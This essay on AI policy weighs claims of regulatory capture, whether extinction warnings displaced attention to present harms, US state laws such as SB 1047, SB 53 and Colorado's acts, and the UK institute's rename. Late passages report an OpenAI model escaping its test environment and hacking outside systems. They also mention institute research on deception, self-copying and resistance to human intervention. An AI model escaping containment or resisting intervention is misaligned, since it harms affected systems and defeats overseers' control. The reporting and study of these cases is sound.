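People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture sometimes mean that the companies want strict rules, and sometimes that they want weak ones. The economist George Stigler made the idea that companies want strict rules famous in 1971, when he argued that established companies welcome regulation that keeps out newcomers. Raji's objection to licences reflects the same suspicion. If that theory is right, the leading AI companies should have campaigned for the remedies that the safety framing produced.

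Altman called for licences, but much of the industry opposed strict rules. In June 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licences because they looked like "picking winners". By 2024, according to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign in Washington against strict rules for frontier models, with help from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, by critics at the AI Now Institute, notes that large parts of the industry also fought SB 1047, even though the bill covered only a narrow class of advanced models.

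The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation to affect competition. One of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered because training a model might cost a billion dollars, which would keep newcomers out anyway.

Many companies opposed the safety framing once it led to binding rules, so it was not simply a tool for them. Some of these opponents had little to gain from licences. Meta and IBM released models that anyone could download, which a licensing system might have restricted, and Nvidia sold chips across the industry. Companies were much more willing to accept the framing when it led to voluntary tests, as in the White House commitments of July 2023.

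The campaign against frontier rules may have changed some minds in Congress. In 2023 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI and called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he said he was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on advanced models. Politico credited the lobbyists with causing key lawmakers to retreat. But Lieu, who has a degree in computer science, also had a year to study the subject, and none of the catastrophes he feared happened in that time.

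Congress passed no law on the safety of frontier models between 2023 and 2025, which was the outcome these lobbyists wanted. But it might well have failed to pass one without them. It had also failed for years to agree on a general privacy law, even though several of the same companies said they supported one.

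## Whether concern about extinction displaced concern about present harms

Many campaigners for the ethics framing believed the extinction warnings of 2023 were drawing attention and money away from people whom AI was already harming. That June, an editorial in the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial. In October, Joy Buolamwini argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had expressed a version of this worry in Nature in 2016, before ChatGPT existed.

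The displacement claim is that concern about extinction leaves present harms with less of some limited resource than they would otherwise have had. Showing that safety research grew faster than ethics research would not be enough to prove it, because the money for safety research might have come from donors who would never have funded ethics research. Critics have variously identified the resource as public concern, news coverage, money, research effort and legislative time, and the claim could be true of one and false of another.

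Concern about extinction could displace concern about present harms even if the extinction risk is real, because officials and journalists have limited time and take cues from one another about what matters. The people whom biased software harms often have little political power, so their problems are the easiest to postpone. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the result "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with speculative future risks. The essay *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) argues that talk of extinction also helps companies recruit staff, attract investors and influence regulation.

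Others argue that concern about extinction and concern about present harms support each other. Both camps blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, and a duty to test models and report the results could help with both kinds of harm. People who hear that AI might be catastrophic may also become more alert to its other faults. Some safety researchers make the reverse complaint, that working only on biased algorithms would be futile if AI slipped out of control.

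### Three experiments on public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk reduce public concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the UK and the rest in the US. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential threats, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times.

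Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
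|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made a catastrophe seem more possible but did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, which people still considered more likely. The only sign of displacement was a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The larger third study found a slight rise instead, and its p-value implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a large fall is unlikely.

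The experiments measured the effect of a few headlines immediately after people read them, so they cannot rule out an effect from months of coverage. The control group also gave up nothing, whereas an editor who runs a story about extinction has to leave out another. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

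### Why a legislature may behave differently

Survey participants can rate two dangers as serious without choosing between them, but a congressional committee has limited time, and a morning spent on bioweapons leaves less of it for hiring software.

Legislators also have room to ignore public opinion on AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that people rank AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. They cite research showing that elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues the public ranks low. Researchers have seldom surveyed those elites about AI (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025), so most of the evidence has to come from what governments did.

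The American record offers little evidence that concern about extinction displaced concern about present harms. Biden's 2023 executive order covered both, and its safeguards for people's rights led to stricter duties than its reporting rule for large models. Congress passed no frontier safety law, but in April 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Hearings about licences may still have taken up time that a bill on bias needed, but nobody seems to have measured this.

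The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models fits the claim of displacement better, since its drafters removed discrimination from the listed systemic risks but kept loss of control. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil note in *AI going rogue?* (2026) that Yoshua Bengio, a leading voice on extinction risk, chaired one of the working groups that drafted the code. His role is evidence of access to the drafting process, but companies and the US government were pressing for lighter duties at the same time, which could equally explain the shorter list. Late technical standards and fears about competitiveness explain the EU's delay to its rules on hiring software better than displacement does.

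### Two studies of researchers

Roytburg and Miller wanted to know how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They sorted papers and people as follows:

1. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025.
2. They kept papers that used at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard irrelevant ones. This left 6,442.
3. They labelled a paper "pure" if all its matching terms came from one list. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.
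4. They labelled authors in the same way, using all their papers, and mapped who had written with whom. They left out anyone with only one paper.

They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. But by their own count, 51% of the authors on the map were mixed, which is hard to reconcile with such a deep divide. Their other figures suggest an explanation. Safety authors had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2% with other ethics authors. Suppose 1,000 collaborations join two safety authors. Then 361 more must join a safety author to someone outside the camp. If all those outsiders are ethics authors, 773 collaborations must join two ethics authors, and the share within a camp is

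(1,000 + 773) ÷ (1,000 + 773 + 361) = 83.1%.

The match is exact and leaves no room for a mixed category, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a camp. Either choice hides many of the people who connect the two fields.

The divide is still real. More collaborations stayed within a camp than the roughly 51% expected if these authors had chosen partners without regard to camp. Other results are weaker than they first appear. Chains of up to five co-authorships connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance, but they connect only 15.0% of pairs within ethics. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the camps, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile, but the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the camp labels at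 random.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted 3,550 papers into ethics and safety by origin instead of vocabulary. The 1,770 ethics papers are the proceedings of two conferences, FAccT (the successor to FAT*) and AIES. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 1,780 papers from an earlier review and from the websites of selected laboratories and researchers. One of the pair then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three topics.

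Some topics belonged almost entirely to one side. Ethics papers dealt with algorithmic management at work and how people could challenge automated decisions, and the research often involved those affected. Safety papers dealt with self-improving systems and monitoring a model's written reasoning. Researchers on both sides worried about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, though often for different reasons. For example, ethics researchers wanted explanations so that people could hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers wanted them to prevent the failure.

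How a study sorts papers partly determines how much overlap it finds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count a FAccT paper about tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules as ethics, so they can record a shared interest. Roytburg and Miller had "jailbreaking" on their safety list, so they would count the same paper as safety. Their list also had "explainability", which could include a paper about explaining loan decisions to customers.

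Neither study tests displacement, because two fields can grow side by side without taking anything from each other. Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of pure safety and pure ethics papers, which makes it hard to argue that safety displaced ethics at these conferences. But two of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics, and many safety researchers publish elsewhere. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers had become more similar to ethics papers. This would be odd if safety were displacing interest in ethics, although they warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

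### Coverage and money

Extinction takes up a small part of the news about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of coverage around the world, found societal risks in 50.6% of the articles it sampled and existential risks in 7.24%. In American coverage, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that 21.6% of articles from left-leaning outlets and 20.8% from right-leaning ones dealt with misinformation, while system safety and failures got little attention. These totals do not show whether stories about bias became rarer after the spring of 2023, and they count a front-page warning from Geoffrey Hinton the same as a short item on an inside page.

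Grants to critics of present harms grew after the warnings. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023 it gave the organisation $1.33 million over three years. Timnit Gebru's institute received a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, without giving a timetable.

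These are only a few grants, and some of the decisions may date from before the warnings. AI safety still had much richer funders. But without AI safety to fund, the Facebook fortune behind Open Philanthropy would probably have gone to other causes effective altruists favour, such as global health, and not to Buolamwini or Gebru.

Displacement is more likely inside companies, where the same managers fund work on both extinction risk and present harms. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) mentions that Google moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its trust and safety team. The move did not necessarily reduce the group's work, however, and companies rarely publish what they spend on either field.

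### What "AI safety" should include

In March 2024 a committee that advised the White House held a panel on what the term "AI safety" should cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly were different projects and needed different names. He thought most researchers on bias were scornful of extinction risk, and he suspected bias researchers of broadening the term to end work on that risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wanted people to name the particular danger they meant, such as deepfakes.

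Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought the opposite had happened. She said that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always understood safety broadly, and that the new British institute had narrowed it to technical problems with future models. She is right that many people worked on harms of this kind before the institutes existed. But according to Albergotti, the only people who used the phrase "AI safety" for most of the previous decade were a small group worried about catastrophe, and people who studied bias considered their work a separate field.

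Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad meaning of "safety" because the boundaries of a field influence who gets grants, whose work researchers read and which experts governments consult. Their argument does not depend on who used the term first. If "safety" means only catastrophe, a minister who invites safety experts to a meeting may not think to invite anyone who studies bias. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would judge every project by the harm it might prevent and include both groups in political discussions.

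Broadening the definition, however, does not add staff or working hours. Albergotti compared the idea to making America's workplace safety regulator responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions as well. He also warned that disputes over diversity could damage work on bioweapons if one body handled both. Within a year the British institute announced that it would not work on bias, so a broad definition did little to protect the subject there.

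In a 2023 post titled "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", Emily Bender objects to the idea that there was ever a single field to divide. The history largely supports her. Yudkowsky founded his institute 14 years before the first fairness workshop, and the people around each had different concerns and different funders, so they were not dividing a common budget. They competed mainly for the attention of the same journalists and politicians. Bender still sees that competition as a loss. In a 2026 episode of her podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, she called it "so terrible" that Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-time advocate for workers, was repeating warnings about runaway AI.

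### Which warnings move people to act

Warnings of extinction are unlikely to be using up the public's willingness to act if they leave most people unmoved. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked which would most and least motivate them to take an action such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

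The researchers suggest that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond more to dangers they can relate to their own lives, but their test did not compare these explanations. The test had only three messages per theme, and one unpopular sentence about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score. Several of the researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than contacting a politician. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, so even the most popular theme might not lead to political demands.

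People's behaviour provides some evidence. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the modest turnout at AI safety protests with local meetings about data centres that had to move outdoors to fit everyone in. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the letters and the summit of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers were reporting suicides linked to chatbots.

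A longer argument can change minds, at least among people who choose to listen. At a Harvard book talk that included a two-sided conversation, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The survey did not measure later political activity.

The best evidence that the two worries can support each other comes from focus groups in July and August 2026, which the research firm Engagious describes in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Participants turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. The first version began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives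 did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and catastrophe now seemed plausible to them.

The firm changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the incident may not be the only cause. In the first round, people had already supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These included government testing, reports of dangerous incidents, export controls on chips and more local control over data centres. Campaigners for such a package may not need to settle which danger matters most.

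The evidence supports a different verdict for each resource:

| Resource | Did concern about extinction displace present harms? | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Refuted as a large, immediate effect | Experiments that last for months |
| News coverage | Untested, though extinction gets a small share | Counts from before and after spring 2023 |
| Money | No sign of it in the foundation grants of 2023; untested in companies | Company budgets for each kind of work |
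| Research effort | Untested; only the separation of the camps is supported | Records of researchers and students changing fields |
| Legislative time | Untested, with one suggestive case in the EU's code | Committee calendars and reasons for changes between drafts |

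## Two framings in American state law, 2024 to 2026

Congress held hearings on AI but passed little, while state legislatures passed many AI laws. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. Two bills from 2024 applied similar legal tools to entirely different problems. Colorado's bill addressed discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, while California's addressed disasters that the very largest models might cause.

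### One standard of care, two problems

Supporters of the Colorado bill used the language of the ethics framing. A press release from one of its sponsors, *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (Manny for Colorado, 2024), promised AI with "fairness and ethical considerations" at its core. In California, Senator Scott Wiener combined the safety and security framings. His bill covered weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes that a model might commit with little human supervision.

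The table compares the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| | Colorado SB 24-205 | California SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Unlawful discrimination by an AI system | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack or a poorly supervised model |
| Who is regulated | Developers, and the businesses that use their systems | Developers; owners of large computing clusters |
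| Trigger | The system is a substantial factor in a decision about education, work, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services | Training takes more than 10²⁶ operations and costs over $100 million |
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe; no release if the risk is unreasonable |
| Other duties | Yearly impact assessments; notice, explanation and appeal for the person affected | A safety protocol, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut the model down |
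| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Penalty | Up to $20,000 per violation | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%; damages |

"Reasonable care" is the standard courts apply in negligence cases. Both bills therefore relied on what Deborah Stone would call an inadvertent story, in which a careful company would have prevented the harm. They differed over which company had to be careful. Colorado's legislators put the duty on both the firm that wrote hiring software and the employer that bought it. Wiener put it almost entirely on the developer, which remained responsible for a modified copy of its model until someone else had spent more than $10 million retraining that copy. That clause worried companies such as Meta, which let anyone download their models.

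Each bill left out the harms the other addressed. SB 1047 did not cover a simple program that ranked job applicants, however many people it misjudged, because the program was far too small. Colorado's bill gave the state's attorney general no authority over a model that could help someone build a biological weapon unless somebody also used it for decisions such as who got a mortgage. Neither bill gave the victims of these harms a new right to sue.

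### Newsom's veto

The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement of 2023, co-sponsored SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. Meta, Google, Andreessen Horowitz and several of California's Democrats in Congress opposed it. According to the law firm Linklaters, OpenAI argued that it would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California". Anthropic won some amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it still found parts "concerning or ambiguous". *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry.

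The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that Wiener had defined the problem by the size of the model. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security". It would also impose strict standards on a large model doing something trivial. He wanted legislators to ask whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

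Colorado's legislators had defined the problem similarly four months earlier. Wiener replied that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to the trade publication Legal Dive.

### From liability to disclosure

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a study from a group of academics. They included Fei-Fei Li, as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports. Li, a Stanford computer scientist and entrepreneur, had publicly criticised the bill. In its final report, in June 2025, the group took no position on any bill. It recommended more disclosure of developers' safety practices, outside evaluation of models, legal protection for whistleblowers and the collection of incident reports. The law firm Fisher Phillips says the group preferred evidence-building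 and standard disclosures to "prescriptive controls".

Wiener began 2025 with a modest bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and public computing. In July, within weeks of the report, he added disclosure and incident reporting requirements. The timing is good evidence that he took up the experts' proposals. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

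| Clause | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Care | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
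| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop the model and its training | No such duty |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | The framework describes the developer's use of outside assessors |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Penalty | 10% or 30% of computing cost, plus damages | At most $1 million per violation |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

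SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $10 million, and later ones of $30 million, for a model that cost $100 million in computation. The maximum penalty in SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in its top tier. An analysis by the California Legislature lists amendments that weakened SB 53 before it passed. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and stopped cities from regulating frontier models themselves. SB 53 requires developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public does not see these summaries.

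One good reason to require disclosure is that reports on models and incidents could give legislatures the evidence to write stricter rules later. A legislative analysis of SB 53 quotes a warning that early measures based on thin evidence may prove useless, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. The duty to follow a published framework also gives outsiders a standard to hold developers to. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation. But each company writes its own framework, so a developer can limit its obligations by promising little.

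Oddly, Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which still singles out the largest models by the amount of computation used to train them, with the same threshold. SB 53 dropped the ban on unsafe releases, the shutdown duty and most of the penalty. Newsom may have changed his mind about thresholds after reading the experts' report, but it is at least as likely that he had cared more about the burden on companies than about how the problem was defined.

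New York went through the same sequence in six months. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which prohibited the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers, both stricter than California's rules. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

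### Colorado repeals its law before using it

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, the state's AI law, in May 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. They tried and failed in the 2025 regular session. Polis called a special session that August, but legislators' only change to the law was to delay it from February to June 2026, Government Technology reported.

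In April 2026 Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court. A magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April and the US Justice Department joined xAI's side, according to the consultancy Enterprise DNA. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised not to enforce the law that summer while a replacement was pending. On 14 May Polis signed the replacement, which was sponsored by Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who had sponsored the 2024 act.

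The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers nearly the same decisions as the old law, apart from legal services, but it treats them as a problem of information. It drops the duty of care, the yearly impact assessments and the duty to tell the attorney general about discrimination. Suppose a landlord rejects a tenant partly because of a software score. Under the new law:

1. The landlord must have posted a notice that it uses such software.
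2. Within 30 days of the rejection, it explains what part the software played and how to ask for more information.
3. The tenant may correct false personal data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable".
4. If the landlord ignores these duties, the attorney general must usually give it 60 days to put things right before suing.

Nobody has to check in advance whether the software rejects Black tenants more often. A tenant sees only one decision, and would need to see hundreds to detect that pattern. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, made a similar objection, complaining that the bill "removes many important safety and testing requirements" (EPIC, 2026).

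Some clauses do favour the person affected. A human reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and may not simply defer to the software. Developers and users can both be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, in proportion to their fault. Neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. But the legislature gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of an employee. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

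### What state committees considered

Before legislating, many states asked a committee to study AI. Migineishvili and colleagues found such committees in 31 states and read the 18 reports they had published. For each of nine areas, they gave a report no points if it ignored AI's benefits, one for a passing mention and two for a real discussion. They scored its treatment of risks the same way. On government services, the reports earned 30 of 36 possible points for benefits and 21 for risks. On health, they earned 23 for benefits and 17 for risks. No report mentioned any risk to agriculture.

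The researchers then compared the reports with 65 documents from the research literature on AI risk.

| Risk | Research literature | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% |

On this evidence, the ethics framing had reached state governments but the safety framing mostly had not. (The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks and weapons, but no whole number of reports out of 18 equals 13%, so the table's figure of about three reports is probably right.) The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the literature consists of documents chosen because they classify AI's risks, while many committees were also told to find uses for AI. The sample also includes California's 2023 report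 on generative AI but not the experts' report of 2025.

The remedies were mostly training, risk assessments, human oversight and transparency. Migineishvili and colleagues wrote that the possibility of slowing or refusing AI adoption was "largely absent". New Jersey's committee argued that the learning curve was too steep to allow delay. Of the 35 outsiders who advised it, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. Even SB 24-205, the most demanding state law on discrimination, did not ban any use of AI. A business that followed its paperwork rules would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. The cities that banned facial recognition in 2019 had gone further.

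### Washington as a rival venue

Companies that disliked state laws could also try to take the decision away from the states. They used the innovation framing, arguing that 50 sets of rules would slow American firms and help China. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described how opponents of nuclear power brought more and more venues into the dispute. Supporters of AI wanted fewer venues and preferred Congress, where bills on frontier safety had repeatedly stalled. A federal override would leave companies largely unregulated if no federal rules replaced the state ones.

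In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Some of the clause's supporters voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, so the margin overstates the opposition. But the opponents did include Republican governors and senators, who objected partly because the clause threatened laws protecting children and musicians.

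President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from them. In the order, Trump named Colorado's act and claimed that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to override state AI laws. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so an override would need support from some Democrats, who are unlikely to agree without federal safety rules attached.

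### Framing, lobbying and cost

Lobbying helps explain why all of these laws became milder, but it explains the differences between them less well. Many of the companies that fought SB 1047 also wanted the federal override, but they lost that vote in the Senate, and California and New York then passed their own laws. The industry was also divided, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

Compliance cost explains more. SB 53 applies to a handful of developers, most of which already published safety frameworks, so it mainly made an existing practice mandatory. The 2024 Colorado act would have required yearly assessments from employers, landlords and colleges across the state, and every legislator has some of them in their district. The law firm Lathrop GPM notes that businesses objected particularly to the risk-management and assessment duties, which legislators then removed. Federal pressure probably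 hastened the repeal but did not start it, because Polis had asked for changes on the day he signed the act, months before Trump's election.

Framing is more useful for explaining which parts of the bills survived. Colorado's legislators kept their list of important decisions, and California's kept the 10²⁶ threshold and the focus on catastrophes, although Newsom had asked for an approach closer to Colorado's. A simpler explanation is that Rodriguez and Wiener each wrote both versions of their own bill and reused the text.

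The discrimination framing may also have become a handicap once the president attacked it by name. But Illinois's civil rights law has forbidden employers to use discriminatory AI since January 2026, and that ban is still in force. It does not require yearly assessments. One state is thin evidence, but this suggests that the paperwork requirements hurt Colorado's act more than its focus on discrimination did.

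## From "safety" to "security" in government, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, founded at the time of the Bletchley summit, the AI Security Institute. In June the US government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments dropped the word "safety", but their different replacements were an early sign that they were not making quite the same change.

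### Paris and Munich

In Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, France hosted a successor to the Bletchley summit and named it the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance, three weeks into his term, told the delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

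Their reasons differed. Vance wanted less talk of danger, while the UK government, at least officially, wanted more. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, British officials complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national safety.

Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the institute's new name three days later at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of defence and foreign policy officials. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised that the institute's tests would not keep any product off the market. But while dropping "safety" from the name, he repeated the main fear behind the safety framing, saying that losing control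 of advanced AI would be catastrophic and that people must avoid it at all costs.

Kyle spoke of risks to people's way of life and to national sovereignty, which resembles what Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde called a securitising move. But he asked for few exceptional measures. Companies could still refuse the tests, and the clearest departure from ordinary politics was that Britain would share the results with its allies but not discuss them in public.

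### Whether the British institute's work changed

The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change" and announces that it will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) repeated this ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, and added that other programmes in his department were covering those subjects. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected the priorities that the team had "always focussed on".

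Two UK government documents from 2023 contradict "always". *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised work on every risk from bias and misinformation to loss of control. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding policy paper, listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test.

The AI Safety Institute (2024) did run such tests. It invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model, playing a friend, to recommend careers. One invented teenager liked French and history. If the profile gave this teenager affluent parents, the model recommended diplomacy in 93% of cases and work as a historian in only 4%. With less affluent parents, the shares were 13% for diplomacy and 74% for historian. The researchers tested career advice because different advice could lead to different earnings.

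Bias was never a large part of the programme, though, and the institute was already moving away from it. In the same 2024 paper, the team said it would next focus on psychological effects and on how AI influences what people believe. Before the institute existed, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* had already left bias and discrimination to other national and international bodies.

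The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, allows a fuller comparison.

| | Before the new name | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Dual-use capabilities; societal impacts; system safety and security; loss of control | Cyber misuse; dual-use science; criminal misuse; autonomous systems; societal resilience; human influence |
| Bias | In the founding remit, with published tests | Not among the six risk areas |
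| Loss of control | Deception, self-copying and resistance to human intervention | The same subjects, with a 50-task test of whether a model can copy itself across the internet |
| Crime | Mostly cyberattacks and weapons | A separate team, working with the Home Office |
| Secrecy | Methods confidential; selected results published | Part of the research programme unpublished; selected results published |

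Kyle's promise held up well on loss of control. The AI Security Institute's *UK AISI's Alignment Team* describes research on systems that pursue harmful goals outside human control, and warns that no known technical fix is reliable for AI beyond human level. The institute also funds outside research on the problem through grants described in *Our priority research areas*. The problem is very close to the one Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had wanted governments to take seriously.

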